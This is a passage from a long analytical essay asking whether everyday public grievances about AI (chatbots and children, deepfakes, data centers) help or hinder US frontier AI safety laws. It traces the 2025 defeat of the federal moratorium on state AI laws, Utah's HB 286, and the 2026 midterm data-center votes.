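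Connecticut's SB 5 does not appear to have replaced a frontier law. IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line* describes it as a compromise after three years of debate and a veto threat against a separate framework that nearly passed in 2024. That framework mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems, so the proposal Connecticut gave up was also a consumer AI law. SB 5's whistleblower section, a small frontier measure, might not have passed without the bill's popular sections on chatbots and children.

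### Fallout in milk and the treaty of 1963

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for anyone who hopes to build on everyday distrust. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in the open air. Wind and rain spread the fallout, and strontium-90 from it passed from grass to cows to milk. The body stores strontium-90 in bones and teeth, as it does calcium. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers began collecting children's baby teeth to measure how much they contained. Many parents who had no views on nuclear strategy now had a reason to oppose the tests, and in November 1961 thousands of women marched in cities across the country under the name Women Strike for Peace.

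In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the previous October, and both wanted to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. Public alarm about fallout in milk also made a ban easier to defend, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. A household worry had helped produce an agreement on nuclear weapons, and supporters of the spillover argument hope something similar will happen with AI.

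Milk became safer after the treaty, but weapons continued to improve because the treaty still allowed underground tests. To win the support of American military leaders, President Kennedy promised a vigorous underground program, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

Public concern then fell. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer reports that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, compared with 16% in 1964. The issue soon disappeared from such surveys. One interpretation, which supports the rival argument, is that the treaty solved the part of the problem that people experienced directly, and most of them stopped thinking about the rest.

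Boyer gives several reasons for the decline. The treaty and later agreements created an illusion that the risk had diminished, and underground tests no longer produced pictures of mushroom clouds. His other reasons have little to do with the treaty. Hopes for cheap nuclear power gave the atom a friendlier image, nuclear strategy had become a reassuring and highly technical subject that most people left to experts, and the Vietnam War took over the attention of many activists.

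Relations between the superpowers had also improved after the Cuban crisis, so some of the calm may have been reasonable. Part of the fall could also have come before the treaty was signed, since the two survey figures are five years apart.

It also isn't clear that the partial ban replaced a better one. Negotiators had tried for years to ban underground tests too, but they couldn't agree on how many inspections each country would allow on its territory. Without the fear of fallout, they might not have reached any treaty. Governments went on to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and limits on missiles in 1972, when few Americans named nuclear war as their main worry. A treaty banning all nuclear tests didn't open for signature until 1996, and it still hasn't entered into force.

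The parallel between a nuclear test ban and consumer AI laws fails in two ways. Fallout was a single grievance, and one treaty could remove most of it, but a chatbot law does nothing for people who are angry about layoffs or deepfakes, so most people would still have reasons to distrust AI after it passed. A treaty also needs agreement between rival powers, and the chance to reach one may come only once in a decade, whereas a state legislature can pass a chatbot law in one session and a frontier law in the next, or strengthen a weak frontier law after an accident.

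The closest AI equivalent of underground testing is probably a law that moves data centers away from homes and schools. Neighbors would no longer see or hear the buildings, but the models running in them would be just as capable. If Pennsylvania moved the planned data center to an empty valley two counties away, the woman would lose her most pressing reason to attend a meeting about AI.

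## How separate grievances joined to defend state AI laws

A data center's neighbors may lose interest in AI once the building goes somewhere else. A federal ban on state AI laws can instead draw many groups into the issue at once, because it threatens laws that each of them cares about. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed such a ban, and within six weeks parents' groups, unions, writers and Republican governors had helped to defeat it. The ban would also have blocked frontier AI laws, so the episode is a test of whether everyday grievances can protect them.

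The 2025 proposal, a form of preemption called a moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules. The House text, quoted in Fortune (2025), applied to "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decision systems.

That wording selects laws by the technology they regulate, regardless of the harm they address. It would have covered a chatbot law for children, a frontier AI law and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from misuse by AI. A mother who wants limits on chatbots and a researcher who fears engineered viruses could both oppose the ban without agreeing on what makes AI dangerous. They would find it harder to pass a law together, because they would have to agree on its text.

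No state had enacted a frontier AI law when the fight began, so the coalition was protecting states' ability to pass one later. Many of its members had no reason to think about such laws.

### The ban and its opponents

Republicans put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. By then, the moratorium exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. The exemption might have protected a law that makes some deepfakes a crime, but not SB 53, which relies on civil fines.

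Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but its provisions must concern federal money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to broadband grants. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on these rules, accepted his version (Mintz, *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium*, 2025). States would have had to choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving money from the $42 billion program.

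Supporters argued that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. In November 2025 the economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on his assumption that companies would adopt AI faster.

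His count of 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025 is better evidence that companies face a tangle of rules. But a moratorium with no federal standard would have solved that problem by leaving companies with very few AI rules.

Opponents of the ban had many different reasons. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, spoke against it in a speech on civil rights (Congressional Record, *AI Civil Rights Act*, 2025). *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers* (Cochrane, 2025), published on Fox News' website, made a conservative case against it. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, led a coalition of 77 organizations. The opposition also included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Maria Cantwell, the Senate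 Commerce Committee's senior Democrat.

State officials had reason to oppose the ban even if they did not distrust AI, because it would have reduced their power and put their broadband money at risk. The National Conference of State Legislatures, for example, called the proposal misguided without naming any harm from AI. The long list of officials who opposed the ban is therefore weaker evidence of public grievances than the list of parents' groups and unions.

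### The exceptions for children and artists

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had opposed the moratorium partly because it threatened the ELVIS Act and laws on child sexual abuse material. At the end of June she and Cruz announced a compromise. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, it would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, while keeping the link to broadband money.

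The reported exceptions did not include frontier laws. If the deal had held, a state that wanted the broadband money could not have enforced a law like SB 53 until 2030.

The exceptions also applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. More than 130 organizations objected that AI laws burden AI by design, so companies could challenge nearly all of them in court. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, argued that even laws like the ELVIS Act might become unenforceable. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had not consulted it on the language.

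Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours after making it. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, quotes her as saying its language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

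That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he had lost. The count was probably close a day earlier. Forty-seven senators caucused with the Democrats, and News From The States reported that three Republicans besides Blackburn would probably oppose the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists another Republican, Susan Collins, as a sponsor of the amendment. Those 51 senators would have been a bare majority without Blackburn, and a compromise that satisfied her might have won some of them over.

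Frontier laws may therefore have survived because an exception was badly written. If Cruz had offered parents and artists a better-written one, they would have had much less reason to keep fighting.

### A poll about children

During the fight, Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 59% opposed putting a ten-year preemption of state AI regulation in the budget bill. Among Republicans, 50% opposed it and 31% supported it.

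Opposition to the ban looked higher when the question included an argument. For instance, 81% agreed that AI brings risks and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." Opposition was 70% on a question that said a ban could undo protections for children. The 59% figure is the safest guide to opinion on the ban itself, because people's tendency to agree with statements they are given could have raised the other two.

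Most of the published results are about children. For example, 93% of voters worried that children would see highly sexualized AI-generated content, and 86% preferred protecting young people online over avoiding regulation for the sake of growth. None of the published questions mentioned weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophe. The poll therefore shows that voters were receptive to a campaign about children, but not whether they wanted to keep frontier laws.

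Most voters (73%) wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, so many might have accepted preemption if it had come with federal protections. Republican senators were probably most worried that 52% of voters said the moratorium made them less likely to support the budget bill, compared with 15% who said it made them more likely to.

### How little the winners said about catastrophe

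Cantwell's office collected statements against the compromise in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Thirteen groups or coalitions stated their opposition, some without giving reasons, and none mentioned a catastrophe. The longshore workers' union wrote about automation in ports and warehouses, the Electronic Frontier Foundation about robocalls and self-driving cars, and several groups about children.

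Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that later defended a frontier bill in Utah, used its statement to warn that children's safety laws and the ELVIS Act were at risk. It may well have chosen those examples because Blackburn cared about them. Cantwell's staff also chose and shortened the statements, so groups that worried about catastrophe may have said so elsewhere.

The senators who led the amendment gave similar reasons. Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles. Blackburn said the moratorium could have let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, came closest to the version of spillover in which people distrust companies, praising the states as a check on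 what may be the most powerful corporations in history.

Political pressure over everyday AI thus protected the states' freedom to pass frontier laws, which partly supports the fifth premise of the spillover argument. This isn't spillover, though, because the everyday grievances didn't make anyone support those laws.

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, and most of the same officials opposed them again. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced the officials' letter to Congress. The letter listed scams, chatbots that feed delusions and inappropriate conversations with children, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). SB 53 was law by then, and Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block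 AI Laws* (2025) mentioned its rules on catastrophic risk when describing the state laws at stake. News coverage now included catastrophic risk, but the reasons reported from the letter were still everyday harms.

### What the White House offered to spare

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. The attorney general must set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and states whose laws the Commerce Department judges "onerous" lose access to some broadband money. Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress and listed kinds of state law that it must not preempt.

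The advisers' framework followed on March 20, 2026. It is a set of recommendations to Congress, reproduced in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). It treats everyday grievances more generously than the order does:

| Subject | What the order told the drafters to spare | What the March framework recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Children | State child-safety laws | Spare states' general laws protecting children; make AI services reduce risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm |
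| Data centers | State laws on AI infrastructure, except general permitting reforms | Spare state zoning; protect households from higher electricity bills; speed up federal permits |
| Fraud and consumer protection | Not named | Spare states' general laws; strengthen action against AI scams |
| Deepfakes and artists' voices | Not named | Consider a federal right against unauthorized digital replicas |
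| Jobs | Not named | Training and research, without new regulation |
| States' own use of AI | State laws on buying and using AI | Spare them |
| Catastrophic risk | Not named | Bar states from regulating AI development; have security agencies study frontier models |

Under the March framework, the Pennsylvania woman's town could still use state zoning law to keep the data center away from the school, and Congress would try to keep the data center from raising her electricity bill, so she would have little to gain from joining a fight over preemption.

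Frontier laws, by contrast, are exposed under both documents. The order requires the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. It also asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. SB 53 and the Illinois law are natural targets because they work mainly through published plans and incident reports.

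Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the March framework would bar states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers when others misuse their models. The restriction on penalties matters because one likely route to catastrophe is a person using a model to build a weapon. In place of state regulation, the framework recommends that security agencies learn about frontier models and plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. It doesn't recommend that developers publish safety plans or report incidents.

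State laws that address everyday grievances are also less protected than the table suggests. The order's exceptions apply only to the draft law, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law. The framework protects laws "of general applicability." A ban on child sexual abuse material clearly qualifies because it applies however someone makes the images. SB 243 may not qualify because it applies only to companion chatbots. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* reads the exception more broadly, as protecting state child-safety laws in general.

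Congress had passed no preemption law by the end of November 2026. Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, has consistently argued that without such a law, neither the president nor a federal agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### A frontier bill with child safety attached

In early 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, tested whether child safety provisions could protect a frontier AI bill. His HB 286 would have required large developers to publish one plan for catastrophic risks and another for protecting children, and it would have protected whistleblowers. Model Republic, a newsletter that supported the bill, describes it as largely a copy of SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold.

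On February 12 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fiefia later withdrew the bill. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the letter for the bill's failure.

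Public support for AI accountability did not prevent HB 286's defeat. Deseret News (2026) cites an Institute for Family Studies survey of 6,200 voters, including more than 500 in Utah. More than 70% of the Utah voters wanted AI companies to be seriously liable if their systems cause significant damage. Supporting liability is different from wanting companies to publish a plan, but the result makes it unlikely that voters demanded the bill's defeat.

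Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill* presents the letter as a broken promise to leave children's laws alone. But the frontier half of HB 286 seems to have caused most of the opposition. News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* reports that Republican leaders oppose laws on developing AI, while the speaker of the Utah House says a companion-chatbot bill will go ahead. Senator Dan McCay objected that HB 286 went beyond child safety, according to Butler Eagle. Cabrera's (2025) *‘States must act’* reports that Governor Spencer Cox made much the same distinction two months before the letter. He said that government shouldn't tell companies how to develop AI but would get involved if they gave his child a sexualized chatbot.

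Fiefia replied that his bill would not regulate development and that companies would only have to explain how they would keep people safe. The disagreement matters beyond Utah because the March framework would forbid states to regulate "AI development." States would lose nearly everything in their frontier laws if requiring a published safety plan counts as regulating development, but most of SB 53 might survive if it doesn't.

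At a panel in December 2026, Fiefia proposed that states keep authority over issues such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A good argument for this division is that a family can complain to a state attorney general about a chatbot, whereas an engineered virus released in Ohio would spread to other states, and federal agencies know more about weapons than any state does.

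The danger is that states would give up their frontier laws before Congress had passed one. Fiefia seems aware of this. He doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, planned to reintroduce his Utah bill, and criticized a proposed federal frontier law for overriding state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI." His division makes sense as a final arrangement, but for now it would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government, which has done less about it than the states have.

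At the same panel, Butler suggested that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, replied that companies need a consistent national standard because differing state definitions create uncertainty and impose heavy costs on small businesses. If states could add stricter rules to Butler's federal law, companies would still face many of the differences between states that Schruers wants to remove.

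### Whether frontier advocates should want these allies

The 2025 vote is the best argument for a broad coalition. AI safety groups could hardly have brought in 17 Republican governors on their own. State attorneys general have lawyers and a public platform, and the longshore union alone represents more than 40,000 workers. The win also seems to have strengthened some ties within the coalition. A bipartisan group of state legislators who work on AI policy told Andrews that the moratorium had "further united us."

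Butler told the December panel that voters themselves increasingly see AI, surveillance and data centers as one issue, citing protests over data centers and public concern about Flock, a surveillance technology company. But people can be angry about data centers and Flock without connecting them. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to data centers rose in 2026 while views of AI as a whole hardly changed. Butler's claim is more plausible for activists, who meet at the same hearings.

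Allies may leave the coalition once they have what they want. Blackburn said states should be free to act until Congress passes "federally preemptive" laws on children's safety and privacy. Artists may be closer to a settlement of their own. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorized digital replicas, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in June 2026 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). The recording industry's trade association says American AI developers support it too. If it becomes law, musicians will have less reason to defend Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and so less reason to oppose preemption.

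SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 in the same month that it won two laws on digital replicas, which suggests that groups sometimes remain allies after getting laws they wanted. Artists also have a dispute with developers over training on copyrighted work, which the March framework leaves to the courts. If Congress protects children in a separate law, supporters of preemption can no longer offer that protection in exchange for limiting states' powers. EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* describes a separate law as possible because child safety appeals to both parties more than preemption does.

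Opponents can also divide the coalition by party. After losing in the Senate, Cruz blamed "radical left-wing groups" that wanted "woke AI," along with Newsom and a teachers' union leader, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Trump's executive order singles out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as a source of "ideological bias." A frontier bill that depends on support from civil rights groups may therefore become a Democratic cause, even though Republicans have as much reason as Democrats to fear a biological weapon.

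The partisan label did not work in July 2025 because too many well-known Republicans were also defending state AI laws. It might not hurt frontier laws much anyway. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, wants a federal framework to distinguish protections "such as child safety and transparency" from Colorado's approach. Transparency is most of what SB 53 requires. Workers and tenants who want protection from biased software have more to fear from partisan labels, and frontier advocates could be tempted to abandon them.

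Another objection is that a coalition built on everyday grievances will produce rules about those grievances, as Leicht and Masley both expected. In Utah, the chatbot and deepfake bills went ahead while the frontier bill, HB 286, died. Campaigners can answer that HB 286 failed because of pressure from Washington, and that Illinois passed its frontier law in a session with many consumer bills. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, so it doesn't show that a coalition of parents and unions can pass a frontier law against the industry's wishes.

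The alliance has a much stronger record of defending state AI laws than of passing new ones, and even in defense, its unity depends on what Congress offers its members. Concessions could win over frontier advocates as easily as anyone else. If Congress proposed strict duties for the largest developers in exchange for overriding every state chatbot law, people who care mainly about catastrophe would have good reason to accept, and the parents who helped them in 2025 would lose those state laws.

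## What the 2026 midterm vote on AI and data centers did for frontier bills

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected the Congress that will decide whether to override state AI laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won both houses, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. AI was a major issue in an American election for the first time, though candidates talked mostly about data centers. The campaign and its aftermath therefore test whether everyday distrust of AI matters enough to voters to move politicians, and whether that pressure extends to frontier bills or only to other AI laws.

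### What voters meant by "AI and data centers"

The NBC News exit poll asked voters how much "AI and data centers" had influenced their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% called the issue "crucial" and another 33% called it a "major" factor. Voters could rate as many issues this highly as they liked, and some ranked much higher. In the exit poll results published by CBS News (2026), about 90% rated corruption as crucial or major, and 89% rated the cost of living that way.

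Voters in CNN's exit poll chose a single top concern. According to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. These add up to 100%, so AI was apparently not an option, and the question doesn't measure how many voters would have put it first.

The NBC question also combined AI and data centers. The woman in Pennsylvania might have answered "crucial" because of the data center near her children's school, while a neighbor might have given the same answer because he fears that AI will escape human control. News reports obscured this by relabeling the question. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centers, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers," and Crowell & Moring mention both subjects.

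Some of the concern about data centers was also concern about the cost of living. Isabel Nissley, a Cincinnati radio reporter who covers the environment, said in WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) that people were already making hard choices about money and feared what they would have to cut if electricity bills kept rising. A voter worried about those bills could call both the cost of living and "AI and data centers" crucial.

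Still, some voters raised the subject without being asked by a pollster. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). But the issue often mattered less than party. CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed a new data center in their area, yet they predominantly voted for Republican candidates.

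### Whether opposition to data centers is distrust of AI

In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. About two-thirds said AI will harm society more than it will help, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit. So at least about 9% of voters opposed a local data center without thinking that AI does more harm than good. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to help society were more open to having a data center nearby. That fits the idea that people generalize from a grievance about data centers to AI as a whole, but their dislike of AI could equally have come first.

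The two-thirds figure is about 10 points higher than the 57% of adults who told ABC in October that AI was bad for society. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that opinion changed in three weeks:

- Undecided people can't explain it, because 99% of ABC's respondents answered either "good" or "bad."
- High Democratic turnout can't explain much of it. Democrats were only 7 points more likely than Republicans to expect a negative impact in the Annenberg center's spring survey. An electorate with ten points more Democrats and ten fewer Republicans would have raised the total by less than a point.
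- Age probably worked in the other direction. Voters tend to be older than the general population, and ABC found that adults under 30 were the most negative.

The wording is a more likely cause. ABC's question was about whether AI is good or bad, while the exit poll's was about the harm it will do. Someone who finds AI useful today but expects it to do harm later might have counted as negative only in the exit poll.

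In an August 2026 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centers in their community (Talking Points Memo, 2026). Opponents explained their reasons in their own words, most often citing environmental damage (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI or its industry (13%) and utility costs (10%).

So at most a fifth of the opponents gave distrust of AI or the industry as a reason. One of them wrote that AI should be "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment," which is close to the argument for a frontier law. Others in that group may have been thinking of layoffs or rich executives. The survey supports Masley's view that the backlash is mostly about data centers themselves, though it also shows that a minority oppose them because of their views on AI.

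### Forty-one local votes

Published counts of the local ballot measures on data centers range from 33 to 46. The most detailed is in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. On November 3, voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

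The other totals count different things. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gives "at least 33" from another group's tracker. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports 46 of 47 because it includes six votes held earlier in the year. NDTV Profit's figure of 43 cities can't refer to November 3 alone, since there were only 41 measures that day and Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four of them.

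Most of the measures were also milder than The New Republic's headline suggests. Of the 27 that passed, five were full bans and twelve were partial bans. Three were six-month moratoriums, two were nonbinding statements of opposition, and the other five dealt with zoning, voter approval and financial guarantees. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the most common approach was to cap electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts.

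Mother Jones reports that 77% of voters across the measures rejected data center development. Almost the same share of voters nationwide opposed a local data center in the exit poll, so these towns may not have been unusually hostile, even though citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures.

None of the measures that Bonatesta lists puts a safety condition on an AI model. They determine where a company can build and how much power it can use, so a company that can't build in one town can still train the same model in another. WVXU expects that Ohio projects with permits will largely go ahead.

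The town ballots gave people no way to support a frontier law, because a town has power over land but can't realistically supervise the world's largest AI developers. The results therefore don't show that voters would have rejected such a law. They show that everyday distrust can produce binding rules when people have a nearby target and a direct vote, neither of which a frontier bill offers.

### How much money the two AI networks spent

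Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the question of AI regulation. Public First supports stricter rules, and its donors include Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. Leading the Future wants light federal rules and has support from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit gives their results:

| Network | Spending | Congressional candidates backed | Winners |
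|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races not yet called |

The opponents of strict regulation won at least 85% of their races, compared with 59% for its supporters, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some with little record on AI. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

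Sledge's interviewees thought the groups had pulled back because the public had turned against AI. That may be true of Leading the Future. But Public First, whose position on regulation was the popular one, also largely stayed out of the general elections, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Candidates may not have wanted visible help from anyone connected with an AI company, or both networks may have thought money went further in primaries, where fewer people vote.

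Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed may not share its position on AI regulation. Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida after the group spent over $2 million on ads for him, came out in favor of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" and said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids."

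### Races where frontier AI and everyday distrust met or parted

| Candidate | Race | Record on AI | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (Democrat) | New York's 12th district, June primary | Architect of the RAISE Act, a frontier law | $15 million for him, $8 million against | Lost |
| Scott Wiener (Democrat) | California's 11th district | Author of SB 1047 and SB 53 | Support from Public First | Won |
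| Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Colorado's 8th district | Architect of Colorado's AI Act, a consumer AI law | $977,000 for him in the primary, $600,000 against his Republican opponent | Won |
| Valerie Foushee (Democrat) | North Carolina, March primary | Co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI | More than $1.6 million for her | Won |
| Doug Fiefia (Republican) | Utah Senate, June primary | Author of HB 286, a frontier bill | None reported | Won |

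Bores's defeat is the best-known result against a supporter of frontier regulation. Miller and colleagues attribute it to the industry's money, but Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, so money alone is a poor explanation. His defeat is also weak evidence of how popular his law was, because Democrats in upper Manhattan were choosing among fellow Democrats and could have preferred another candidate for many reasons.

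His defeat may have hurt the industry more than it helped. NDTV Profit reports that the defeat mobilized AI safety advocates, and that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees strongly objected. A legislator who supports a frontier bill next year may have less to fear from the network, but only because of a fight among people who already cared about frontier AI.

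Rutinel made his record on a consumer AI law central to his campaign and beat a sitting Republican. A group founded to promote AI safety helped elect him, so supporters of consumer AI laws and of AI safety can back the same candidate. But his win doesn't show that a frontier law attracts voters.

Wiener has the closest connection to frontier regulation of anyone newly elected. According to Crowell & Moring, he wants federal safety requirements, independent checks on whether companies meet them, and fines if they don't. He was a well-known Democratic legislator running in a very good year for Democrats, so it is hard to tell how much his AI bills helped.

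In North Carolina, a Public First group backed Foushee, who defeated a more progressive Democrat, Nida Allam. Neither Miller and colleagues nor NDTV Profit reports where either woman stood on data centers, so their accounts don't establish that the race set advocates of frontier regulation against opponents of data centers. Since the election, Foushee has promised to regulate chatbots and to seek federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI.

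Fiefia's primary is unusual because the Democratic wave can't have affected it. He beat Senator Dan McCay, who had objected to HB 286, by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican voters evidently did not punish Fiefia for writing a frontier bill that a Republican White House opposed. It is harder to say whether they rewarded him for it, since he had also written a law on social media users' data and may have had local advantages unrelated to technology.

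### What a Democratic wave can hide

Many Democrats who campaigned against data centers won. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on building data centers, unseated Governor Greg Abbott. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after attacking his vote for data-center tax breaks. Miller and colleagues list others, including three House candidates in Pennsylvania.

But Democrats won nearly everywhere. CBS News (2026) said the election was clearly a referendum on President Trump, whose approval stood at 38% in CNN's exit poll. In such a year, a Democrat was likely to win with or without campaigning on data centers. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that calling this an AI election was "wish-casting." His industry group would prefer that his view be true, but the results don't contradict it.

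Public First's record shows the influence of party. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists $960,000 that Public First's network spent to support Rhett Marques in his primary. Marques, an Alabama Republican, then lost a district that legislators had redrawn to favor his party. Leading the Future, which is on the other side of the argument over AI regulation, spent about $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points.

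Abbott's defeat is also hard to interpret. He had changed his position and said Texas would stop issuing permits for data centers, although some permitting continued. If data centers had decided the race, the change might have helped him, but voters may not have believed it, or it may have come too late. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, thought an earlier and stronger stance might have improved Abbott's result, but that he probably would still have lost.

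The August survey comes closest to separating the effect of data centers on people's votes from the effect of party. Among opponents of data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to choose the Democrat when the researchers compared people with similar party loyalty, ideology and demographics. But Trump was loudly promoting data centers at the time. Dislike of him could have led an independent both to oppose data centers and to vote Democratic, and the comparison wouldn't remove that effect.

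The climate advocacy group Climate Power also says Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters in its exit poll (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). A party can have an advantage on an issue without gaining votes from it, especially if the same voters prefer that party on most issues.

A better test would compare how the vote changed since 2024 in similar districts, based on whether a data center was proposed there and whether candidates campaigned on the issue. But that would still measure only how data centers affected the vote. To learn whether frontier AI moved votes, a pollster would have to ask about it separately.

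But politicians can respond to an election without knowing why people voted as they did. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective said in the NDTV Profit story that members of Congress will now fear voters on AI much more than the industry's spending. If members believe that voters want AI regulated, a frontier bill may benefit even if those voters were reacting to data centers.

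### What moved in Congress

Lawmakers in both parties had proposed bills on data centers, frontier models and hacking before the election. Crowell & Moring describe most of them:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from data-center costs | The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance it, before amendments and a final vote |
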